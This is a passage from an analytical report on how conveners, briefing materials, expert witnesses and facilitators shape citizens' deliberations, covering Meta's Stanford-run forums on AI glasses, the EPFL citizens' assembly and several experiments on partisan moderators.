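| People themselves, following social norms | 59.2 → 67.9 | 46.6 → 49.4 | 70.3 → 83.5 |
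| The workplace or school | not asked | 62.7 → 80.4 | not asked |
| Governments | 31.6 → 38.9 | 30.4 → 36.0 | 14.9 → 15.2 |
| Companies | 22.7 → 23.9 | 23.0 → 34.1 | 15.2 → 15.2 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 21.5 → 19.6 | 16.0 → 18.7 | 15.5 → 16.0 |
| Nobody, because there should be no rules | 35.8 → 24.3 | 26.8 → 17.4 | 46.8 → 45.4 |

These answers make it unlikely that the list hid a large American majority for banning the glasses in public. About two-thirds of American participants wanted people to decide for themselves there, and fewer than four in ten wanted governments to decide. But nearly two-thirds opposed having no rules in public places. The proposals covered who should decide, not what the rules should be, so the answers could not show which rules participants had in mind. Indian participants were more willing to involve governments. After deliberation, 74.1 per cent supported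 government decisions about public places and 71.4 per cent supported letting people decide for themselves, so many must have supported both.

All of these proposals are about how people use the glasses. Participants could favour government rules for wearers, but no question covered government rules for what Meta builds into the glasses or does with the recordings. Several participants said in discussion that they feared companies and governments would get hold of personal footage.

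The forum did cover data sharing, but the main results of the American report contain no proposal on it. The report's introduction mentions the trade-offs of "sharing data in exchange for AI development", and two items on data sharing appear only in a table that compares urban, suburban and rural participants. One was about sharing personal financial data to get help with investments or a tax return, and the other about sharing preferences to get recommendations for things like holidays. Both tie sharing to a benefit for the person who shares. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average for financial data after deliberation was 4.5 in cities, 4.6 in suburbs and 3.1 in rural areas. Weighted by the number of participants in each kind of area, the overall average was about 4.2, which is on the unwilling side. For preferences it was about 5.3.

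The table includes those two items because the answers differed by place. Stanford did not publish the full questionnaire with the report, so there may have been other data-sharing questions on which city and country agreed. Participants did answer questions about data, so it is unfair to accuse Meta of keeping it off the agenda. It is fairer to complain that readers cannot see most of those answers, which concern the company's business more directly than anything else in the forum.

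### The same questions for a future full of AI glasses

The repeated questions are a small test of framing, because a future in which glasses are common might make them seem inevitable. Asking about that future did not raise support for the more permissive proposals. American support for user control was 85.5 per cent for the present and 82.6 for the future, and support for glasses that decide for themselves was 16.0 and 16.2. The largest gap was on glasses that ask first, a more permissive option, which had less support for the future (40.5 per cent) than for the present (46.0). Support for letting people decide for themselves about public use was similarly steady, at 67.9 and 66.3 per cent.

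This is evidence against strong framing effects, but the test was weak. The same people answered both versions, and someone who has just rated user control 9 out of 10 will probably do so again a page later, if only to be consistent. Giving each version to a random half of the participants would have removed that pressure. The test also can't show whether the choice of options affected the answers, since both versions offered the same three proposals.

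### Views of AI rose after every forum

In the three AI forums that Meta ran with Stanford on its own account, participants also said whether AI had a positive impact on their everyday life, their work environment and their personal life. Stanford combined the answers into one measure. The percentages who saw a positive impact were:

| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
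| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 | 4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 | 8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 | 4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 | 11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 | 11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 | 8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3 | 83.1 | 11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 | 9.0 |
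| 2025 | India | 77.7 | 82.3 | 4.6 |

The text of the American report gives a 9.7-point fall in the US figure between the 2023 and 2025 forums, but the after-deliberation figures in the table, 54.4 and 47.2, show a fall of 7.2 points.

Eleven rises out of eleven can't be luck, and they would please a company that sells AI products. The obvious suspicion is that the forums persuade attendees to favor AI, and the published figures neither confirm this nor rule it out. In 2025 a control group answered both questionnaires, but Stanford's reports compare it with the attendees only before the event, to show that the two groups started with similar views. Without the control group's later answers, nobody can tell how much of the rise the forum caused.

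Chang and colleagues compared participants' changes of opinion with those of a control group for the 2023 policy proposals, but not for the question about AI's impact. American participants' rating of chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points out of 10. The rating fell by 0.37 in the control group, which had not attended, so more than a third of the participants' fall had nothing to do with the forum. Of the 36 proposals compared, the forum made a statistically significant difference on 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two in each country, so the forum clearly changed some opinions in Spain and probably few in the United States.

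Even if the forums did cause the rise, steering is only one possible reason. Between the two surveys in 2023, the share of participants who had tried ChatGPT or something like it rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country, and they may have liked it. Participants also became more critical on some issues. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 per cent. The wearables forum likewise made Americans more positive about AI in general but turned them against always-on glasses, which a briefing designed as an advertisement would probably not have done.

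### The chatbot and the automated moderator

Before the wearables event, participants could put questions to a chatbot that Stanford had loaded only with the briefing materials. It declined questions that the materials did not cover. This should keep invented facts out of the discussion, but it also means that the chatbot could not fill gaps in the briefing. A participant who asked how another country regulates cameras in glasses, for example, would have got an answer only if the briefing covered it. The chatbot was used by 56.5 per cent of the American participants and 85.2 per cent of the Indian participants.

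Software also ran the small groups. Stanford's platform keeps a queue of speakers, prompts quiet participants, steps in if someone is abusive, and moves the group from one proposal to the next. In 2023 each turn could last up to 45 seconds. The Democracy Technologies reporter watched some groups sit in silence because participants didn't know they could end their turn early.

After the wearables forum, 20 per cent of the American participants and 50.9 per cent of the Indian participants agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". Their answers do not show what they had noticed. Some may have counted a prompt to speak, or a reminder of the arguments against a proposal, as influence, and majorities in both countries also agreed that the platform tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments. Indian participants agreed with more statements of all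 kinds, and half thought that the AI assistant on the glasses should decide how people use them in public, so some of the gap between the countries may come from a habit of agreeing. Still, one American in five is too many to dismiss, particularly since every room used the same software. If it were biased, it would affect the whole forum, whereas a biased human facilitator would affect one table. Stanford could have asked the people who agreed which way they felt pushed.

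### The case for letting companies convene

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, makes the main argument for the forums. A small group inside each company already writes the rules for its AI, and the public learns about them only when something goes wrong. A forum at least gives the company informed opinions from people it would not otherwise hear. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) regards the forums as a start, along with Anthropic's exercise in drafting principles for its AI with about 1,000 members of the public. She also writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to encourage deliberation through institutions.

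The arrangement with Stanford also gives some protection. The lab runs the sessions and releases the final report itself, and it has published figures unfavourable to Meta. After two days of discussion, fewer than 40 per cent of Americans thought that AI glasses would help them do what they want or need to do, either in daily life or at work. The lab also published the 20 per cent figure. The reporter from Democracy Technologies, who had access to live transcripts, described awkward software and some participants who were unsure why Meta was consulting them, but reported no attempt to push a group towards an answer. This is useful evidence about how the discussions were run, though the reporter saw only a few of the forum's many rooms.

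### The case against

None of these protections covers the choice of subject and proposals, where Meta has the most influence. Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies agenda-setting in global citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that even public bodies rarely approach deliberation as neutral parties, and that "a ceiling has been set" before participants or experts are chosen. A company faces less scrutiny than a government when it sets such limits, because voters can't remove its executives.

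Outsiders also need to know who vetted the material. The wearables reports credit "a distinguished advisory committee", which also supplied many of the experts, but name none of its members. A reader cannot check whether the committee included a privacy campaigner or anyone with ties to the industry. The Industry-Wide Forum did better, because Stanford named the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, among those who vetted the briefings, along with academics from two Indian institutions and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Collective Intelligence Project had advised on the forum from its launch. It was therefore partly checking its own project, a minor conflict that readers can see only because Stanford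 published the name.

Stanford's lab also has closer ties to Meta than a regulator would have. Meta's AI experts work with the lab on using AI to improve deliberation, and Meta supports the outside researchers who evaluate data from the forums. These ties don't show that the lab has softened a result, but a lab that hopes to run next year's forum has a reason to accept the sponsor's choice of subject.

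The summaries of the results also present the product more favorably than the full reports do. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* leads with user control and omits how few Americans expected the glasses to be useful. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* omits this too. It also reports support for wearables tailored to each culture and for agents that respond to emotional cues. Neither finding appears in the American or the Indian report, but both closely resemble findings from the 2024 forum on agents. An industry expo held a session on the results in June 2026, which AWE's *Accelerating Adoption for AI Wearables* (2026) advertised with the question "What Do Consumers Want?"

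### What Meta did with the results

Meta made no commitment before the 2023 forum about how it would respond. Kris Rose, its head of governance insights, told Democracy Technologies that it was fair to ask for such a commitment. After the 2024 forum, Stanford announced that Meta would publish more about how it was using the results and that the Stanford lab would hold calls with past participants to tell them what had followed.

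Meta names only one product change in its overview of the programme, updated in March 2026. It credits the metaverse forum with "a direct role" in adding mute assist, a tool that detects speech automatically, to the options for people who build public worlds in Horizon, its virtual reality platform. The change is modest, and it is hard to tell whether Meta would have made it anyway. For the two 2025 forums, Meta reports findings but no product changes, although it says its wearables teams receive briefings. Meta says its forums often deal with long-term questions, so changes can take time.

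Democracy Technologies suggests that a company could commit in advance to a specific response, as some governments do. For the wearables forum, Meta could have promised to explain in writing, within a year, how well its glasses meet any proposal that most participants supported. Since most American participants supported user control, Meta would then have had to explain how well the glasses provide it.

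## Briefing materials and the choice of experts

Most people who join a panel on AI know little about the subject, so they depend on the reading material and speakers the organiser chooses. A live speaker, unlike the chatbot at Meta's wearables forum, can answer questions that the briefing does not cover. But the organiser has already decided who speaks, for how long, and whether to present them as neutral or as taking a side in the dispute.

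### How organisers assemble a pack and a witness list

The organiser's staff usually write the briefing pack, and an advisory committee checks it. Some organisers involve a wider group. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a national deliberation in Tanzania on how to use newly discovered natural gas. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, officials and politicians from all three main parties contributed to and approved the script of the briefing film. Rivals who must all approve a text will catch most slanted claims, but they may also agree to leave out anything that embarrasses all of them.

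A witness list is harder to control, because people can say no. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) examines three citizens' juries on wind farms that met in Scottish towns in 2013–14. Roberts had also co-written the project's own report, so the paper is partly a self-assessment, though a fairly critical one. A stewarding board agreed on possible witnesses, and the organisers then had to persuade them to give up Saturdays in different parts of the country. They approached 25 people to get seven, and one of the seven was a board member who stepped in because the organisers could find nobody else. Two-thirds of those approached had no time, and half of that group mentioned family or caring duties. The organisers invited several women, but none could come.

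None of the projects that Roberts and colleagues compared paid witnesses for their time. Unpaid witnesses need some other reason to attend, such as a strong opinion or an employer who counts the talk as work. On AI, this probably favours companies and universities, whose staff give talks as part of their jobs, over people such as a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm. The witness list can therefore end up unbalanced even if nobody intended it.

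Roberts and colleagues rank the ways of choosing witnesses by how much say the jurors have. Jurors naming their own witnesses comes first, selection by the advisory committee second to last, and recommendations from the commissioner last. Four of the cases they reviewed show the range of this ranking.

| Event | Who chose the witnesses | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Citizens' Summit, England, 2007 | The organisers | Five, with no opposing argument |
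| Wind farm juries, Scotland, 2013–14 | The stewarding board | Five per jury: one neutral, two for wind farms, two against |
| Citizens' Initiative Review of a ban on some genetically engineered crops, Oregon, 2014 | The campaign for the ban spoke for itself, and the organisers found the opponents | Three for, two against |
| Second "Get to Know Nuclear" jury, South Australia, 2016 | The jurors, from a list of 200 names | 31 |

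The South Australian jurors had added 40 of the 200 names themselves. A royal commission had recommended that the state look into storing other countries' nuclear waste, and the state government was keen to pursue the idea. Two-thirds of the jurors, who had picked their own experts, rejected it under any circumstances, though their choice of experts may not be the reason.

Letting jurors choose the experts has drawbacks too. Newcomers may not know on the first day whom they need to hear, and they may pick people who already agree with them. In longer processes, organisers often choose the opening speakers and let jurors choose later ones. Involve, which ran Climate Assembly UK, sets a standard that assembly members select at least some of the witnesses or evidence. Splitting the choice is a sensible compromise, but the opening speakers influence whom jurors think of asking next.

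### Who speaks as neutral, and for how long

The Scottish organisers asked their neutral witness to explain the context "rather as a teacher might" and asked the other four to argue from their own positions. The neutral witness is probably the most influential of the five, because jurors know to discount an advocate. Neutral witnesses are also hard to find, because anyone who knows a contested subject well enough to explain it has usually taken a position on it or works for somebody who has. The organisers of the Oregon reviews, in which panels assess ballot measures on behalf of other voters, had particular trouble finding them.

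Witnesses may also misunderstand their job. The Scottish witnesses' brief was to help jurors understand the topic and reach their own view. When the researchers interviewed the seven witnesses six months later, at least three thought their role had been to educate the jurors, and four doubted jurors could learn much in the time. One said, "I don't think people exercise a huge amount of thought." A witness who thinks this way can easily present a disputed judgement as a fact the audience doesn't know.

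Speaking time matters as well. At the 2007 climate summit, which the environment department held to inform its climate policy, the government's speaker had 20 minutes. Business, the trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five minutes each, and nobody argued against the government's approach.

On the second day of the Scottish juries, after the witnesses had left, two of the organisers sat in as "information officers". They referred jurors to the handbook or the presentations when asked, or when a misunderstanding was affecting the discussion. Without this, one confident juror with a wrong figure could mislead a whole table. But it meant that the organisers, who had also written the handbook, decided what counted as a misunderstanding.

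### The 2007 events on nuclear power

A British standards body has ruled on a case about nuclear power in which the facts were in dispute. In February 2007 the High Court found that the government had acted unlawfully in deciding to support new nuclear power stations, because its consultation had been "seriously flawed". The government consulted again later that year, and in September the research firm Opinion Leader Research brought together roughly a thousand people at nine events. They received information about nuclear power, discussed it and gave their views on whether energy companies should have the option of building new stations. Several environmental groups had pulled out of the consultation shortly before the events because they thought it favoured nuclear power.

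Greenpeace, which had won the court case, complained about the events to the Market Research Standards Board. The board enforces the code of conduct of the Market Research Society, Britain's main professional body for market research, which bars researchers from leading respondents towards a particular answer. In 2008 the board upheld the complaint, finding that some of the information was misleading or unbalanced enough to create a real risk of leading the participants.

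The ruling did not find that the events produced the wrong answer. Nobody ran a tenth event with corrected material, so nobody knows how many votes the material changed. The ruling also came too late to matter much, because the government had announced in January 2008 that companies could go ahead. Still, Opinion Leader Research belonged to a profession with a written rule against leading people and a board that hears complaints, while a university or charity that runs a citizens' assembly may not answer to any such board.

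### How far a briefing moves opinion without discussion

Two experiments have measured the effect of briefing material before any discussion. In the New Haven deliberative poll, all participants received balanced briefings on revenue sharing and the local airport before the weekend. A randomly chosen half discussed the airport first, so they had not yet discussed revenue sharing when everyone filled in the questionnaire again at Saturday lunchtime. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) therefore compares people who had only had the chance to read about revenue sharing with people who had also discussed it. It measures opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control.

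| By Saturday lunchtime | People | Change in opinion on revenue sharing | Correct answers about it, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the briefing only | 64 | −0.01 | 27% → 34% |
| Had the briefing and a session on the subject | 68 | +0.31 | 24% → 64% |

The group that started with the airport caught up later, and its opinions on revenue sharing had moved by 0.32 by the end of the weekend. Opinions on the airport shifted less, and the difference between the two groups at lunchtime was small enough to be due to chance. Most people had presumably already made up their minds about the airport, since the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

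The briefing on revenue sharing seems to have had no effect on opinion. But people who received only the briefing also learnt very little from it, judging by a two-question test, probably in part because many had not read it closely. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, attributes most of the change to the deliberations. Each session combined small-group talk with a panel of experts and advocates who took questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the experts from that of the other participants.

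In their Tanzanian experiment, Sandefur and colleagues made sure people took in the briefing. They surveyed 2,001 adults and showed 702 of them the half-hour film about the gas discovery and the arguments for and against various policies. They then invited 401 of those viewers to spend two days in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and 370 came. Surveyors phoned people some weeks later.

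The film taught people something about the gas but did not significantly change their opinions on any of the five policy questions. Among those invited to Dar es Salaam, support for exporting the gas rose by nearly 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Support for spending the money on health and education rather than infrastructure rose by about as much. Support for handing out the money as cash fell by a similar amount, and support for transparency rose by about half as much. Support for saving the money didn't change.

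Both results seem to contradict the research cited by Elstub and Khoban, in which information changes the views of mini-public members more than anything else does, but the kind of information differed. In a citizens' jury, jurors get most of their information from live witnesses they can question. In New Haven and Tanzania, information on its own was a booklet or a film. If people change their minds mainly by questioning a speaker and discussing the answers, all these findings can be true. A convener who wanted a particular answer would then gain more from choosing the speakers than from rewriting the booklet.

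Neither experiment shows that a slanted briefing is harmless. Both used material that the organisers had worked to balance, and a balanced briefing may push some people one way and others the opposite way, leaving the average almost unchanged. Testing a slanted briefing would mean deliberately misleading some participants, which an organiser who wants a usable result has little reason to do.

The Tanzanian results are rough evidence that participants did not simply follow the experts. On two questions they did move towards established opinion. Economists thought that exporting the gas would benefit the country, and the Tanzanian policy elites polled separately opposed cash payments. But participants still wanted to spend the money soon, although the traditional advice from the International Monetary Fund is to save most of it. People who were only deferring to authority would probably have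 moved on saving as well. Participants also became keener on independent oversight and published contracts, which the government was resisting.

### The teachers of the British Columbia assembly

The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform in British Columbia, Canada, gave a few experts far more time with members than any panel on AI has. In 2004 its 160 members, chosen by lot, spent six weekends learning about voting systems. Two political scientists from the University of British Columbia, Ken Carty and Campbell Sharman, wrote the curriculum after consulting an academic advisory board, and gave most of the lectures. David Farrell, who had written the assembly's textbook and later led the 2019 guide to mini-publics, gave a guest lecture. For *But Is It for Real?*, Lang (2007) watched all but one of the weekends and interviewed about a third of the members.

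Control of an agenda can shape a result in several ways, including by excluding problems and solutions and by structuring the decision itself (Lang 2008, *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*). In British Columbia, staff had the most room to influence members through the structure of the decision.

By the autumn, members had narrowed the alternatives to two. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank candidates in districts that each elect several representatives. Under the mixed-member proportional system (MMP), voters choose a local representative and also vote for a party, and extra seats from party lists bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. Members wanted to design a version of each before choosing. The research staff listed the decisions this would require, about five for STV and 15 or 16 for MMP, and recommended starting with STV because members would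 more easily feel they had succeeded. Members had a complete STV system by Sunday lunchtime and went home pleased. The next weekend they got stuck on MMP and finished only an outline. When they voted, STV won by 123 to 31.

A convener who wanted STV could hardly have chosen a better order. But several Canadian expert panels had recommended MMP, so the assembly was going against the usual professional advice. MMP also has more interacting parts, and members had doubts about whom party-list representatives would represent. They had earlier named local representation as one of their three main criteria. The staff promised to help finish the MMP design if it won. MMP would have needed 47 of the 123 STV voters to switch sides. The order probably made the majority larger, but it is unlikely to have created it.

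Other speakers influenced assembly members less than the lecturers did. Members of the public gave more than 350 presentations at hearings around the province, but few of the assembly members Lang interviewed had heard a new argument for a particular system. Campaigners for MMP, including the Green Party and a nurses' union, repeated the same presentation at several hearings. Some assembly members discounted it because the presenters could not answer detailed questions about MMP. After three months of lessons, assembly members could tell who understood the subject, but they judged other speakers in terms their teachers had given them.

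Lang concluded that the assembly was independent enough to make an authentic decision. On the first weekend, members objected to having discussion questions set for them. They later asked for sessions on population figures and voter turnout, which the staff arranged. The province's premier also told his party's legislators to stay away.

Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* and found that experts do influence what members recommend, though this is not always a problem. The influence is strongest when the process is short, the subject is highly technical, or the organiser picks experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Members hold on to their own judgement when they have more time and hear experts who disagree with one another. Panels on AI rarely have that much time, and one that lasts two weekends already meets the first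 two risk conditions, whichever experts the organiser picks.

### The assembly at EPFL

The citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 at the EPFL AI Center, which funded it with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. The centre had invited 7,000 randomly selected people to fill in a survey and received 734 replies. The organisers chose the 40 members by weighted lottery from the 177 respondents who were willing to attend.

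On the first day Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor and co-director of the EPFL AI Center, gave what the centre calls a "factual and accessible introduction" to AI. He covered its history, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs, as well as openly available models and Swiss AI projects. Two members of the national parliament, from the Centre and Green parties, then discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. The following day Salathé spoke again at the expert hearings, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an organisation that promotes technological know-how in Swiss politics. Members began to define the issues they wanted to work on only after these hearings. The centre also lists Salathé among the people involved in organising the assembly, so he was a convener, the neutral teacher and an expert witness.

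The centre did not write the agenda, however. Demoscan, a separate association, designed the process and ran the discussions. Members identified eight clusters of issues, cut them to five and wrote 20 proposals, which the organisers edited on a large screen while members watched. Members had much more control than participants in Meta's forums had, or than the British committees gave their climate assembly.

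One proposal asks policymakers to "ensure sustainable funding" for AI research and development. Its first example is EPFL, and the others include ETH Zurich, other universities and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. The natural suspicion is that members were repeating what the professor had told them. Few people would name Apertus unprompted, and a talk on open models and Swiss projects is a likely place to have heard of it. But the model had come out two months earlier and the Swiss press had covered it, so some members may already have known about it.

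The survey suggests another explanation. Before the assembly met, 57 per cent of respondents had high or very high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies such as Google and OpenAI and barely 2 per cent for social media companies. People who hold those views and want Switzerland to have its own AI would reasonably ask the state to pay universities to build it. They might have written much the same proposal after a lecture by somebody from Geneva or Zurich, perhaps with a different name listed first.

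Many of the other proposals do not look like what an AI laboratory would ask for. Members proposed a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent audit body, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI. That right could restrict the data available to university models as well as commercial ones. In their opening message, members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked that people remain free not to use it.

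Members also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. The centre's final report describes the shift as statistically significant but does not give its size, and there was no control group. Views of AI also became more favourable after Meta's forums, but Meta had a stake in the outcome too, so the comparison cannot show whether learning or steering caused the shift.

The best evidence in the centre's favour is the exit survey. The 39 members who answered gave the EPFL team an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, slightly above the 9.4 they gave to Demoscan and the University of Geneva. Such a high score makes crude steering, such as promoting their own institution, very unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the choice of speakers. Members could judge whether Salathé was fair about what he covered, but they could not know what a different introduction would have covered.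 People who already trust universities are also less likely to look for bias in a professor.

The case therefore shows that a convener can hold the neutral speaking slot, let members choose the issues, and end up as a named beneficiary of the result while the members regard it as fair. Whether the talks produced the funding proposal is unclear, since nobody knows what the same 40 people would have written after hearing someone else. In EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé says he hopes to extend the process to the rest of Switzerland. With assemblies in several language regions, organizers could easily have a speaker from outside the convening university give the introduction in some of them, then see which assemblies still ask for research money.

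## Facilitators and moderators

Experts usually address a panel for an hour or two and then leave, but a facilitator sits with a small group for the whole discussion. Organisers normally tell facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves. Facilitators still make dozens of small decisions in an afternoon, any of which can affect the result.

### What facilitators decide

Facilitators give people turns to speak, so they influence which ideas the group hears early and which it hears when everyone is tired. They summarise, and a point missing from the summary may never reach the group's notes. They rephrase unclear remarks. A man who says he doesn't want a computer deciding about his mother's care might find his remark written on the flip chart as a "concern about accuracy". Facilitators also decide what is off topic and when a discussion has gone on long enough.

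Westin and Montgomerie (2024), in *Negotiating Authority in Facilitation Practice*, studied facilitators' decisions in 15 recorded meetings in Sweden, where public agencies worked with interest groups on policy documents about forestry and large predators. They sorted what the facilitators did into three "power moves". Sequencing sets the order of speakers and topics, framing sets what the conversation is about, and concluding sets how and when a part of the conversation ends.

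In one meeting, two participants began to argue about when to count wolves, which was not on the agenda. The facilitator listened for a few minutes, then suggested they drop the question and call each other later. One of them said he would send a letter instead, and she agreed. Nobody asked why the subject had to wait. In another meeting, a facilitator asked the group how to run future sessions and said he would take their suggestions away for planning. The group accepted this too, although doing so left the decision with the organisers.

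Neither facilitator did anything improper, and Westin and Montgomerie set aside the question of when such power is legitimate. They object that handbooks describe facilitators as neutral people who share power, which hides how much power facilitators use. Three of the four facilitators worked for the agency that had started the process. The participants represented organisations, and many already knew one another. Members of a citizens' panel have usually never attended one before, so they are probably even less likely to question a facilitator's ruling.

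### An experiment with partisan moderators

The clearest evidence of the effects of a moderator taking sides comes from a 2007 politics course at Yale University. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) describes how 107 students voted on their own course requirements. They chose between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long paper, and between taking a final exam on the whole course and taking a midterm and a final that each covered part of it. Vreeland taught the course, and the majority's choice was binding on everyone. The students did not know they were taking part in an experiment.

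The students met in 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. Each group discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned the moderator to stay neutral or to argue for one of the options. Moderators who took a side read out a short argument at the start, another halfway through and a third just before the vote. One argument for the long paper was that three papers need three ideas, and ideas are the hardest part. These moderators also nodded when students agreed with them and shook their heads when students disagreed, but could do nothing else to persuade them. They complained that the script left them feeling paralysed.

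| What the moderator did | Writing: students who voted for three short papers | Exams: students who voted for a midterm and a final |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed neutral | 34 of 41 (83%) | 46 of 49 (94%) |
| Argued for this option | 33 of 34 (97%) | 30 of 31 (97%) |
| Argued for the other option | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |

Compared with the neutral groups, support for the short papers was 14 points higher when moderators argued for them, and support for the long paper was 20.5 points higher when they argued for it. On exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option cut support for the popular one by 19.8 points. Arguing for the popular option raised its support by only three points, which could easily be chance.

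That last result cannot show whether moderators have much influence when they side with the majority, because 94 per cent in the neutral groups already chose the midterm and a moderator could add six points at most (a ceiling effect). *Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), an earlier paper on the same experiment, counts how many students changed their minds, which avoids this problem. Of the 58 students whose moderator argued for what they already wanted, none changed. Of the 66 whose moderator argued for something else, or who started undecided and heard a moderator take a side, 25 did. In neutral groups, 15 of 90 changed.

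The neutral figure includes eight students who started undecided and then had to choose. Without them it falls to seven of 82, a fairer comparison with the 58. Most of the 58 were also on the majority's side, where few people switched in any group. Even so, a moderator may be able to hold a majority together as well as weaken it, and the final vote would hardly show this.

The estimates are rough. For the writing requirement, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from just above zero to 28 points for the short papers and 41 points for the long one. The real uncertainty is wider, because the intervals are based on the number of students rather than groups, and there were only about seven to nine groups per condition. But all four comparisons point in the expected direction. The largest effect is also unlikely to have arisen because moderators happened to get students who already agreed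 with them. Before the discussion, only four of the 32 students whose moderators would argue for the long paper preferred it, compared with eight of the 41 in neutral groups. Twelve of the 32 ended up voting for it.

### From open advocacy to neutral practice

The organisers of a citizens' assembly would dismiss a facilitator who gave opinions as the Yale moderators did. The moderators also gave reasons for their opinions, so some students may have switched because they learnt something useful. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the moderators' arguments from the effect of their endorsement. The students also heard no experts and had 15 minutes, whereas an assembly has days.

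Spada and Vreeland nevertheless think that they underestimated the influence partisan moderators have outside the experiment, because their students understood the choices well and the moderators had no power over them. In Porto Alegre, the Brazilian city where residents help to set the budget, Spada watched moderators interrupt and shout, and heard them warn that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects. This is a fair reason to worry about meetings run by a city's own staff. For a panel with trained outside facilitators, the experiment mainly shows how much damage a facilitator could do by breaking the rules.

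Another part of the same experiment is more relevant to facilitators who follow the rules. The researchers randomly assigned some groups a strict speaking rule, under which everyone had a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice and each turn had a time limit. In the writing discussion, this rule raised the vote for the less popular long paper by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator's open support did. The rule had no clear effect on the exam vote, perhaps because there were so few students with the minority view for it to protect.

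A rule that everyone speaks once is about as neutral as facilitation can be, yet it seems to have changed votes. Open discussion would not have been neutral either, since it apparently helped the side that already had more supporters. An organiser has to choose one or the other, and can easily defend the choice if they make it before knowing which side it will help.

### Group leaders in São Tomé and facilitators in Tanzania

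Experiments outside the classroom have produced different results on how much facilitators matter. The most worrying result comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off west Africa, where the United Nations Development Programme organised a national deliberation on economic priorities, with civil society leaders and public officials leading the discussions. The organisers assigned these leaders to groups at random, and some led more than one group. This allowed Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2011), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, to test whether groups with the same leader were more alike than other groups. They found that who led the group accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

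Groups also moved towards their leader's own views. This finding is less certain, because the researchers asked for the leaders' views a week after the event, and the discussions might have changed them by then. Spada and Vreeland doubt that this explains the result, since the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. The estimate of a third does not depend on the leaders' reported views.

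Sandefur and colleagues designed their deliberation on Tanzania's natural gas partly to test whether facilitators' views influence participants. They randomly assigned participants to 25 groups of about 15, asked the facilitators for their own views beforehand, and told them to encourage people to speak without giving any opinion themselves. Participants whose facilitator favoured a policy were no more likely to favour it afterwards. The estimated effect was 0.02 points on the study's scale for each point of difference in the facilitator's view, and the margin of error makes an effect above about 0.07 unlikely. The deliberation as a whole moved opinion on exports by nearly 0.3.

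The researchers say a leader can distort a result by persuading people, by making them reluctant to say what they think, or by misreporting what they said. To check for the last two, they asked facilitators and independent note-takers to describe the mood of each group. The paper's text reports no link between these descriptions and the facilitators' own opinions. Its table does show one significant link, but the reports leaned away from the facilitator's view, so it doesn't suggest that facilitators were pushing results toward their own views.

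The two events differed in several ways that could explain the gap. The Tanzanian facilitators were trained and supervised, while the leaders in São Tomé were prominent people with positions of their own. The Tanzanian groups did not have to agree on anything, and the results came from each participant's private answers, so a facilitator could not have changed them by misreporting the discussion. In São Tomé the outcomes were the responses of whole groups. Nobody can tell from these two events which difference mattered most. Fishkin also co-authored the Tanzanian study, which tested his own method.

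Citizens' assemblies on AI use trained facilitators, as the Tanzanian event did, but they produce a joint text, as in São Tomé. The private vote at the end gives some protection, though members can vote only on the wording that came out of the small groups. A facilitator's summary therefore matters most at the writing stage. Swiss organisers edited proposals on a large screen in front of the members, which guarded against misreporting.

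### Groups without a facilitator

An organiser worried about all this could do without facilitators, as German planning cells do. Researchers tried this in Magdeburg, Germany, in June 2019, when 17 residents discussed how to make the city centre better for pedestrians. Two groups had professional facilitators who used different methods, and a third, of five people, had only written instructions and templates.

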